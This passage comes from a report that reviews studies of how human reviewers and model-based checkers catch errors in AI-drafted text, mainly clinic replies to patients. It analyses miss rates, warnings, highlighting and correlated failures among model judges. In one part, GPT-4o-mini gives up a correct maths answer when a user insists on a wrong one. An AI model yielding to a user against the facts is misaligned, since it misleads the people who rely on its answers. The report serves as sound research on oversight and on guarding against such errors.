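Takano also had a newer model, Claude Fable 5, rewrite 20 CVs with the ordinary instructions. It made fewer unsupported claims, 4.65 per CV, but 18 of the 20 CVs still contained at least one. It invented no identities, which was the one type of error the reviewer always caught. If this is typical, a reviewer's miss rate could rise as models improve, even while the total number of errors falls.

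### Programming, law and business

The participants in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues all used AI, as did the physicians with draft letters, so neither study compares people working with and without it. An older study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), made that comparison with 47 people doing programming tasks that involved security. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

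In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), law students completed six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a legal tool that retrieves sources) or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, but o1-preview also introduced some hallucinations into what students submitted. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. The students could correct their work before submitting it, so they had missed any invented material that remained.

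Retrieval may have helped because the model hallucinated less or because the students could check its sources more easily. The number of hallucinations in the finished work doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Consultants have also accepted wrong answers to business problems. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave staff at Boston Consulting Group a problem in which a spreadsheet pointed to one conclusion and interview notes to another. They chose it because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who did not. Because the study compared aided and unaided work directly, it is good evidence that a wrong answer can mislead people who could have found the right one.

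Many writers suspect that polished text makes people check less, but few studies have tested this. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the concern plausible but reports that none of the clinical studies it found had tested it directly.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to general knowledge questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The study measured confidence, so it doesn't show whether people would have checked the longer answers less.

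Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Claude, found that users were a few percentage points less likely to question the model's reasoning or point out missing context when it produced a finished item such as a document or an app. This is consistent with people checking finished work less, but users may have tested the app or checked the document outside the conversation. People who ask for a finished item may also differ from people who ask for advice.

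### Studies in which reviewers did better

Wu and colleagues, who built the five gates for medical advice, are more optimistic about human review. They argue that their system works well as a safety net alongside human oversight, and cite two studies. One shows, in their words, that "clinicians reliably catch unsafe AI recommendations". The other shows that pharmacists working with a language model detect more serious errors.

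In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues placed 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then displayed doses that supposedly came from an AI system. For two of the six patients, these doses were dangerously high or low.

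The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. That gives a d′ of 1.51, well above the mostly nurse group's 0.97 and about the same as nurse B's. When the "nurse" argued for following an unsafe recommendation, only two of the 38 doctors changed their minds.

The study's summary gives a higher figure, 92%, for rejected unsafe recommendations, but this includes cases in which the doctor didn't stop the recommendation and only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The 29% figure for safe recommendations excludes such requests, so the two aren't comparable. Doctors asked for a second opinion after 36% of safe recommendations, and had asked in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation. If requests for help count as catches of unsafe advice, they should also count as false alarms on safe advice, which would put the false alarm rate between 36% and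 65%.

In the second study, *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave six pharmacists invented patient records containing 91 prescribing errors based on real ones from hospital records. The pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with so few pharmacists the difference was not statistically significant. Among errors that could cause serious harm, they found 66% with the model's help, about one and a half times the share they found alone.

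These mistakes were in prescriptions, and the model was helping to look for them. The study is therefore evidence that a model can improve a human check, but it doesn't measure how well pharmacists catch a model's mistakes.

The evidence on that question is mixed. An expert panel judged that about two thirds of the problems the model raised on its own were not real. When pharmacists used the model, that share fell to 43%, so they probably dismissed many of its false alarms, though their own correct findings would also have lowered the share. But pharmacists found fewer of the dosage errors with the model (43%) than without it (52%). Ong and colleagues suggest that the model lacked current dosing guidelines, and they compare the result to research in which inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists perform worse.

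Using either study to support the gates is also problematic because the five potentially harmful answers in Wu and colleagues' sample had passed the gates. A clinician who reviewed only the blocked and escalated cases would never have seen those answers.

A trial in cardiology also found that human oversight works fairly well. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the answers from AMIE, a medical model developed by Google. The study concludes that cardiologists usually identify hallucinations, and that those with access to the model made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out hallucinations they didn't recognise.

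Clinicians can also be too sceptical. If they disregard most advice, they will rarely follow a bad recommendation, but they will also lose the benefit of good ones. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial in working clinics, a language model raised a red alert when it classified something in a patient's record as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and considered the model's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts judged the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 71.6% of the cases.

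### Why the results differ

One possible explanation for the intensive care doctors' success is that they chose their own doses before seeing the AI's. A doctor who has just settled on a dose will notice if the screen displays one several times as high. But a comparison with the other studies suggests that this isn't enough:

| Study | What reviewers had to catch | Own answer first | Missed the error or followed wrong advice |
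|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Errors in draft letters | No | 65–75% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, single diagnosis | GPT-4's wrong diagnoses | No | 25–31% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, list of five | GPT-4's wrong diagnoses | No | 63–80% |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | Wrong answers to questions | Yes | 35% |
| Festor and colleagues | Extreme drug doses | Yes | 17% |

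The studies count misses differently, so small gaps between the rows mean little. Still, physicians who had already given a correct answer abandoned it about a third of the time. Answering first lets physicians compare the advice with their own answer, but the comparison doesn't show which is right.

How obvious the error was probably matters more. Festor and colleagues used extreme doses and acknowledge that this could have inflated the share of doses that doctors stopped. The planted errors in the draft letters included a misspelt medicine and a missing warning, neither of which stands out in a fluent reply. Obviousness also depends on the reader. In the breast imaging study, the wrong cancer risks were far from the truth, and advanced residents dismissed them, but early-stage residents often didn't.

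Time alone can't explain the difference, since the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had 12.5 minutes per case and the intensive care doctors needed only about seven. But the intensive care doctors were under no time pressure and considered one patient at a time. Neither trial resembles the working conditions of a nurse approving dozens of letters in an afternoon.

The wording of the task may also have helped. The researchers asked the intensive care doctors whether they would stop each recommendation, and told them beforehand that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. Physicians answering patients' messages have a different task, and no one asks them whether the draft is dangerous.

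Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the intensive care doctors and recorded where they looked. These doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more when the recommendation was unsafe, but they didn't look at the patient's chart or monitor any more than usual. Looking at the screen was usually enough to catch an extreme dose, which was displayed there, but it would not have been enough to catch the error in the reply to the knee patient, where the clue was in her own message.

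## Whether warnings, sources and highlighting help people catch errors

A guardrail can pass a suspicious draft to the nurse with a warning, a link to a source or a highlighted sentence, instead of blocking it, and let the nurse decide what to do. In the knee patient's case, this would have helped only if it had prompted the nurse to go back to the patient's message.

A study of warnings, sources or highlighting has to count false alarms as well as caught errors, because an aid that only makes people more suspicious shifts their criterion without changing d′, their ability to tell errors from correct text.

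### General warnings

The simplest aid is a general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" or those that GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, gives its users. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review experiments on warnings and other aids, and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they cite, the ChatGPT warning did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice.

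This is not surprising, since the nurse can't use a sentence that appears on all 1,000 of the clinic's drafts to pick out the 50 bad ones. People may also stop noticing it. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a banner at the top of an AI answer scored 3.11 for its influence on readers, compared with 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Some participants found the warning reassuring. One thought it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, and so trusted the information more.

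Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) disliked vague statements that AI can be wrong and preferred direct requests to "double-check for accuracy". This preference doesn't establish whether they would then double-check.

Warnings about particular weaknesses look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. The nurse would at least know what to look for if told that the clinic's model often leaves out urgent warnings.

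*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) is the fairest test of a general disclaimer because it included good advice as well as bad. Its 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The others saw it with a disclaimer, with the model's less certain words highlighted, or rewritten to point towards the answer without stating it.

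The aids made people rely less on bad advice, but generally less on good advice too. Only the disclaimer helped people choose better between the advice and their own answer, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect of the three.

### Stated confidence

Software could instead show how confident the model is in each answer, so that readers are warned only when confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues, who found that participants overestimated a model's accuracy, also tested whether showing the model's confidence would help.

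The study compared the model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them. The model's confidence comes from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities. People's confidence is their estimate, after reading the model's explanation, of how likely its answer is to be right.

When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' own confidence was higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only 59–60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, d′, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was about 1 for the models and 0.3 for the people. The models' usual explanations therefore gave people little of the available information about which answers were doubtful.

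In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. The researchers then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's own confidence, and found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in this subset.

But their own answers to the questions didn't improve. Most participants didn't know enough to find a better answer than the model's. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, but they would have been right 39% of the time if they had kept the model's answer. The same signal could be more useful in a clinic, because a nurse who learns that a draft is doubtful has more options, such as asking a doctor.

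The models in the study (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are old, but newer ones won't remove the main limitation, which is that a model can be confident and wrong. In the reply to the knee patient, the model could justifiably have been highly confident in each of its five points about swelling.

### Explanations and links to sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations and links to sources help people judge an AI's answers. Each of the 308 participants answered eight hard, two-choice factual questions after seeing the answer of a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.

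Treating each rejected answer as one that the person stopped gives these rates:

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

The first two values of d′ are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links alone helped people reject more wrong answers and accept more right ones, but people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong ones.

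One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. (Jake Moffatt also had a link to Air Canada's correct policy.) When people did open a link beside a wrong answer, they still got the question right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't. People who chose to check may also have been more careful anyway.

The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages. A link that only seems to support a wrong answer can make people more likely to accept it, as with the physicians who gave up correct answers far more often when the model's wrong answer came with a citation.

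Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 16.7% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had a contradictory explanation, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap. Even with a contradiction visible in the explanation, people accepted the wrong answer about 70% of the time.

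These results do not fit well with what experts expected at an MHRA workshop on explainability on 18 March 2025. The experts thought explanations would help people find errors before the errors harmed patients, and would let clinicians accept or override a recommendation with confidence. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

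Part of the problem is that "explanation" can mean two things. The workshop focused mainly on explanations of how a system reaches its output. The explanation a language model writes under its answer gives reasons the answer could be right, which may not be how the model reached it. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, several interviewees mistook such explanations for descriptions of how the model worked.

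Explanations can be useful, since the radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did better overall than those working alone. The workshop participants also recognized dangers such as information overload and blind trust, and recommended careful testing with the people who would use the explanations. The experiments support that recommendation more strongly than the hope that explanations will expose errors.

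### Marking the doubtful passages

Highlighting shows readers where to look, which a general warning can't do. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested four versions of this aid on 12 people. Each person read AI answers about a fictional company's internal affairs and took a short quiz on the facts, and could open the company's documents with one click. Many of the answers contained planted errors.

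Without highlighting, participants got 78.1% of the quiz questions right. Highlighting suspect sentences in one colour raised this to 84.4%. Using one colour for sentences that contradicted the documents and another for sentences the documents didn't support raised it to 87.5%. A fourth version added a short explanation of each mark, but this did not measurably improve scores (86.9%). Participants still tended to rank the more detailed versions as more useful.

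They also opened the documents less often when they had explanations, about 9 times per 20 answers compared with 12 for the two-colour version. The difference could be due to chance, but some participants said that the explanations saved them effort or let them answer at once. Explaining a mark can therefore lead people to skip the check that the mark was supposed to prompt.

The highlighting in this experiment was unusually accurate. The detector, GPT-5, marked all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones, so about 85% of its marks were correct. In a further test, the researchers deliberately gave wrong marks to half of the answers. Participants scored 78.6% on those and 90% on the rest. The lower score is close to the score without highlighting, which suggests that wrong marks cancelled the benefit, although the two sets contained different answers and may not have been equally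 difficult.

The quiz also measured whether people learned the right facts from an answer and its documents. They didn't have to approve or reject the answer, which is the nurse's job.

Another kind of highlighting marks the facts an answer relies on, so that readers can follow it more easily. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading problems were correct. Those with highlighted answers needed 47 seconds for each instead of 62, but they missed more errors:

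| | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 72.2% | 21.2% | 1.39 |
| Key facts highlighted | 54.8% | 15.5% | 1.14 |

The highlighting made students more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong, and may also have made them slightly worse at telling the two apart.

*HoT* points out that highlighting should still improve people's overall accuracy because models are usually right. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, students would judge about 785 answers correctly without highlighting and about 830 with it, but they would miss about 23 errors instead of 14. Highlighting would improve overall accuracy as long as fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong, but it would still be a bad choice for letters to patients because more errors would go unnoticed.

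### Putting the claim beside its evidence

The software can show the evidence on the same screen instead of linking to it. Takano's study of rewritten CVs calls for comparison tools, which would spare readers from having to open a link, a step that most of Theta's users skipped.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes such a tool for a chatbot that analyses data from an online shop. When a user points at a figure in the chatbot's answer, a panel shows how the software calculated it. In one experiment, 90 people who work with data rated the accuracy of ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong. One of these gave the share of visitors aged 45 to 70 who had come through an email, but the calculation had covered visitors of all ages.

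| What people saw | Average rating of wrong statements | Average rating of correct statements |
|---|---|---|
| The statement alone | 1.63 | 1.11 |
| The statement, program code and results | 0.03 | 2.40 |
| The statement and a panel, with errors in red | −2.17 | 2.79 |

In the experiment behind the striking result in the last row, the researchers had marked all four errors in red and none of the correct statements, so people only had to believe the marks. They also gave ratings and didn't have to correct anything, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors they would have fixed.

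The middle row is closer to what happens when nobody has found the error yet. The evidence on the screen included the fact that the age filter was missing, but people's average rating of the wrong statements was almost exactly neutral. More than half of this group had little or no programming experience, so a nurse reading a patient's message should find the comparison easier. But displaying the evidence clearly doesn't ensure that someone will notice a missing step.

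In the knee patient's case, the nurse's chance of catching the error depends on which text the clinic puts beside the draft. The advice sheets support all five of the draft's points, so comparing the draft with them would reassure the nurse. The nurse would have a better chance with the patient's message, with the operation and the swollen calf highlighted.

### Answering before seeing the model's answer

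Psychologists use the term *cognitive forcing* for measures that make people think before they can accept a suggestion, such as asking reviewers for their own answer first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where people made decisions about nutrition with an AI's help. One measure made participants decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. Together, the three measures reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with showing them the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Participants in the highlighting experiment also preferred explanations that didn't measurably help them.

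Later studies often have every participant answer before seeing any advice, so they can't show what difference answering first makes. All 400 participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered first, including those who saw plain advice. So did all the intensive care doctors who judged drug doses, and all the physicians who could change their answers after seeing the model's. A proper test would randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the same wrong draft.

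Bo and colleagues tested advice that hinted at an answer without stating it. People who received it were better at sticking to their own correct answers but needed significantly more time.

Time is also the main objection in a clinic, because a nurse who writes a full reply before opening the draft no longer needs the draft. A short note might be enough, though nobody seems to have tested this for patient messages. After reading about the swollen calf, the nurse would write "possible clot, see today" before opening the draft. The missing warning would then be obvious, because the nurse would have an expected answer to compare the draft with, which the clinic otherwise lacks.

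### Checking a draft against past replies

Past replies to similar messages are another source of expected answers. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) use them in Retrieval-Augmented Error Checking (RAEC), a system they built at Stanford and describe in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*.

RAEC relies on a list of 59 types of error, from a wrong name in the greeting to a failure to escalate an urgent case. Physicians and researchers wrote a first version, a language model suggested additions after reading 1,000 messages with their drafts and final replies, and a physician revised the result. The system then checks each new draft in four steps:

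1. It searches an archive of about 147,000 exchanges for patient messages similar to the new one, filtering by physician, department and specialty.
2. It gives a model judge up to five of these messages and the clinicians' replies, together with the new message, the draft and information from the patient's record.
3. The judge decides whether the draft contains an error and explains why.
4. If there is an error, the judge classifies it using the list.

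With the knee patient's message, the search might find other people with a swollen calf after surgery whom the clinic had told to come in the same day. The judge could then see that the draft gave different advice. (If the clinic had often sent bad replies to such messages, the system could learn the wrong lesson from them.)

To test RAEC, one physician labelled the errors in 100 drafts. The researchers compared these labels with the system's, with and without the past replies:

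| | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts given exactly the same labels as the physician's | 33% | 50% |
| Physician's error labels that the system missed | 72 of 102 (71%) | 43 of 102 (42%) |
| System's error labels that the physician didn't share | 102 of 132 (77%) | 75 of 134 (56%) |

With past replies, the system missed fewer errors and a smaller share of its labels were wrong. But it still missed about two in five of the physician's labels, and more than half of its own labels were false alarms by the physician's standard. The study had only one physician, so it can't show how often two physicians would agree, and 50% may be less bad than it looks.

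The drafts without a flag matter most to a nurse. The physician found errors in 57 of the 100 drafts, while the system flagged 36. At least 21 of the 64 unflagged drafts, about a third, therefore contained an error, even if every flag was correct. The researchers had deliberately included many drafts that an automated check had flagged, so these proportions don't apply to ordinary messages. The miss rate in daily use would probably be higher, because a larger share of drafts would have no flag.

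Chen and colleagues compared RAEC's labels with a physician's to measure how well the system finds errors. Nobody reviewed drafts with its flags on the screen, so the study doesn't show whether a nurse who saw them would catch more errors.

They did use it to compare the drafts that clinicians used with those they didn't. It found an average of 0.27 errors in the 132 used drafts and 0.69 in the 1,438 unused ones. Obvious faults, such as a wrong name or an incomplete answer, were rarer in the used drafts, while missed escalations and missing safety advice were slightly more common. That fits the suspicion that clinicians discard drafts with visible faults and keep the ones that read well. But the used drafts contained only 36 errors, so the increases amount to one or two errors.

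### How flags can leave people worse off

A flag on one sentence also affects how people read the others. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking claims where the model's uncertainty is high, warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the unmarked text. The danger is greatest when a model gives the same false answer every time, because software that looks for inconsistent answers will find nothing to mark.

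Unmarked errors will be common enough for this to matter. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector marked no part of 2,524 of the 10,066 passages that people had labelled as hallucinations, or 25%. A language model attributed 64% of those misses to labelling mistakes. If it was right, and the other labels were correct, the detector missed about 11% of the real hallucinations. The missed errors included overgeneralisations and unsupported details, which are also easy for a person to overlook.

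False flags cause a second problem, known in hospitals as *alert fatigue*. People who check repeated false alarms begin to dismiss all alarms, including the few that matter. This gets worse when errors are rarer.

Suppose that 10 of the clinic's next 1,000 drafts are bad, and that the nurse would catch five of them unaided. The clinic now installs software that flags 80% of bad drafts and 10% of good ones. It flags 8 bad drafts and 99 good ones, so about 93% of the flags are false. The number of errors the nurse catches could change like this:

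| | Of the 8 flagged | Of the 2 unflagged | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Flags, first week | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Flags, after months of false alarms | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In the first week, the nurse takes each flag seriously and trusts the unflagged drafts. The software helps, although the nurse now misses both unflagged errors. Months later, the nurse has learned that flags are nearly always wrong, so the nurse skims the flagged drafts too and hasn't gone back to reading the others closely. The clinic then catches fewer errors than it did before it bought the software.

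The figures for the nurse are invented, and the experiments with highlighting were too short to show whether people change in this way. They also gave participants little reason to change. About 85% of the marks in Kamei and colleagues' main experiment were justified, compared with 7% of the flags at this clinic.

The clinic could raise the threshold so that the software flags only 1% of good drafts. With roughly the same d′, it would then flag about four of the ten bad drafts. The nurse would see 14 flags instead of 107, and four would be right, which is enough for the nurse to keep taking flags seriously. But six bad drafts would arrive without a flag. If the nurse trusted those six and caught the other four, that would still be one fewer bad draft caught than with no flags.

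## How many errors survive both checks, and how that can be shown

The draft reply to the knee patient was bad, and it got past both the guardrail and the nurse. The share of all drafts that do this is the product of three rates:

undetected share = base rate × guardrail's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate among the errors the guardrail passed

Suppose that 5% of the clinic's drafts are bad, that the guardrail misses 20% of those, and that the nurse misses 67% of the bad drafts that get past it. Physicians who reviewed draft letters missed about the same share. Out of 10,000 drafts, 500 are bad. The guardrail passes 100 of them and the nurse sends 67, or about one in every 150 drafts.

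### Why multiplying separate miss rates is unsafe

The 67% comes from physicians who saw planted errors that no guardrail had screened. The clinic's nurse sees only the errors that the guardrail missed, and these may be harder to find. In this invented case, the guardrail catches every easy error and no hard ones:

| | Bad drafts | Guardrail passes | Nurse would miss with no guardrail | Nurse misses with the guardrail |
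|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 400 | 0 | 245 | 0 |
| Hard errors | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| All errors | 500 | 100 | 335 | 90 |

Someone who tested the guardrail and the nurse separately on all 500 drafts would find miss rates of 20% and 67%. Both figures are correct, but multiplying them predicts 67 undetected errors when there are really 90. The nurse now misses 90% of the errors that arrive without having become any less careful. (The guardrail is still worth having, since 335 errors would get through without it.)

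The two checks can also complement each other. Software that compares drug names will catch a switch that a tired nurse overlooks, and the nurse may catch bad advice that the software can't recognise. If the nurse caught everything the guardrail missed, no bad drafts would get through. With miss rates of 20% and 67%, there could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100 undetected errors per 10,000 drafts.

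The number depends on how strongly the misses are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their misses:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If ρ is zero, 67 of the clinic's errors (13.4%) get past both checks, the same number that simple multiplication gives. A modest correlation of 0.24 raises this to 90 (18%).

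A model's mistakes and a person's are likely to be somewhat correlated. In the simulated primary care consultations, physicians often gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model even when they couldn't see its suggestion. A nurse may also read less closely because the guardrail has already passed the draft, and testing the nurse separately would not show that.

The clinic can avoid these problems by testing the checks in sequence. It would plant 500 errors, run the guardrail, give nurses the drafts that pass (mixed with good ones) and count the errors that survive both checks. If 90 of the 500 survived, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 22%, which excludes the 13.4% estimated by multiplication. With only a few nurses, the true uncertainty would be larger because they may differ a lot from one another.

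### Which answers to divide by

The 67 undetected errors are counted out of all drafts. The *residual error rate* is the share of delivered answers that are still bad, and it is usually higher because the checks also stop good drafts.

If the guardrail stops 10% of the clinic's 9,500 good drafts and the nurse stops 10% of the rest, 7,695 good drafts go out along with the 67 bad ones. The residual error rate is then 0.86%, or one in 116. If the guardrail stopped half of the good drafts instead, the rate would rise to 1.5%, although patients would receive the same number of bad replies. If the nurse wrote a sound reply to replace every stopped draft, patients would receive 10,000 replies and the rate would fall to 0.67%.

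A manager needs the number of undetected errors to know how many patients are at risk, while a patient deciding whether to trust a letter needs the residual error rate.

### Different models make the same mistakes

The clinic could add a second model judge. If each judge missed 20% of errors independently, only 4% would get past both, or 20 of the 500. But several recent studies have found that models tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

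Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

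Newer models also fail on the same problems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A few of the 17 may not be real errors, because every model would appear to fail a problem whose answer key is wrong.

Chen also asked the same 79 science questions in two formats. With multiple-choice options, no question was answered incorrectly by every model. When the models had to write their own answers, they all got the same 10 questions (12.7%) wrong. Letters to patients are also written without options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often models would fail together on them.

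Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose that three judges each miss half of all errors, and that any two of them both miss a quarter, as independent judges would. All three could still miss the same error a quarter of the time, or never. Measuring that rate requires counting joint failures directly.

These studies mostly tested models that answer questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested models as judges, with nine models from seven families deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth:

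effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.39. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and at that correlation a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those (9%). Some of these errors are debatable, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagree about many such sentences.

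Organisations often choose a judge from a different company than the model it checks. Gorbett and colleagues tested this approach by having 15 models from five families distinguish true claims from false ones. Their main comparison used simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity rather than its written verdict. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36), but both members of a pair accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% of the time for mixed pairs and 9.8% for same-family pairs). With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

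This is because, in the formula for two checks, the correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest comes from each model's own error rate. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a clinic would learn more from testing particular pairs than from looking at who made the models.

A clinic can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of contradictory claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, because the claims can't both be true. The clinic could ask its judges whether a patient's message can wait a week, and separately whether it can't. But if two judges consistently answered that the knee patient could wait, this test would not expose their error.

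Extra votes help only if most judges can recognise the error. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight model judges. On mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight. Replacing a single vote with a majority of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On graduate-level science questions, where fewer wrong answers fooled most of the judges, the same change cut that share by a quarter.

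### Rejecting an answer and trying again

When a check stops a draft, software can also ask the model for a new one. Watts and Sokol call their version "repeated checking with regeneration" in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, a workshop paper from August 2026. A model writes an answer, and n model checkers vote on it separately. If at least k of them approve, the system releases the answer. Otherwise, the model writes a new one and the checkers vote again.

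If each checker approves a certain answer with probability a, the chance that at least k of the n checkers approve it is:

P(a) = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. Let b be the share of generated answers that are bad, and let g and h be the rates at which a checker approves good and bad answers. Then:

released share = b × P(h) + (1 − b) × P(g)

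failure rate = b × P(h) / released share

cost = (1 + n × c) / released share

The cost is in units of the cost of one unchecked answer, and c is the cost of one check in the same units. The failure rate is a residual error rate because it counts only answers that the system releases.

Watts and Sokol tried this on a problem that asks for the positive value of p that makes the two roots of x² + px + 12 = 0 differ by 1. The answer is 7, and GPT-4o-mini nearly always got it right at first. But when the user insisted that the answer was 5, it ended up with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 attempts, so b is 0.62. Other copies of GPT-4o-mini then checked the final answers. They approved 72.9% of the correct ones and 20.6% of the wrong ones, and six of them voted on each answer.

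The paper says that an answer needed four approvals (k = 4), but its predicted failure rate of 15.5% follows from k = 3. With k = 3, a bad answer has a 10.7% chance of release and a good one 95.1%. With k = 4, the chances are 1.9% and 79.7%. Putting both sets of figures into the formulas gives:

| | Calculated for k = 3 | Calculated for k = 4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 15.5% | 3.7% | 15.6% |
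| Answers generated per 1,000 released | 2,339 | 3,179 | 2,405 |
| Cost | 6.5 | 8.8 | 6.6 |

All three observed results fit k = 3. In an earlier version of the paper (Watts and Sokol, 2024), k was the number of *dis*approvals that triggered a new answer. Rejecting an answer at four disapprovals out of six is the same as requiring three approvals, so the newer version probably changed the definition of k without changing its value. Anyone who copies the setting as now described will get a stricter and more expensive system than the one in the experiment.

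The method cut wrong answers from 62% to 15.6%, a large improvement given that the checker wrongly rejects more than a quarter of good answers. The 156 wrong answers it released were 6.5% of the 2,405 that the model generated, but users see only the released answers, so 15.6% is the rate that matters to them. The system keeps generating until an answer passes, whereas a clinic could escalate a case to a person after two or three rejections.

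### Whether more checkers can drive failures towards zero

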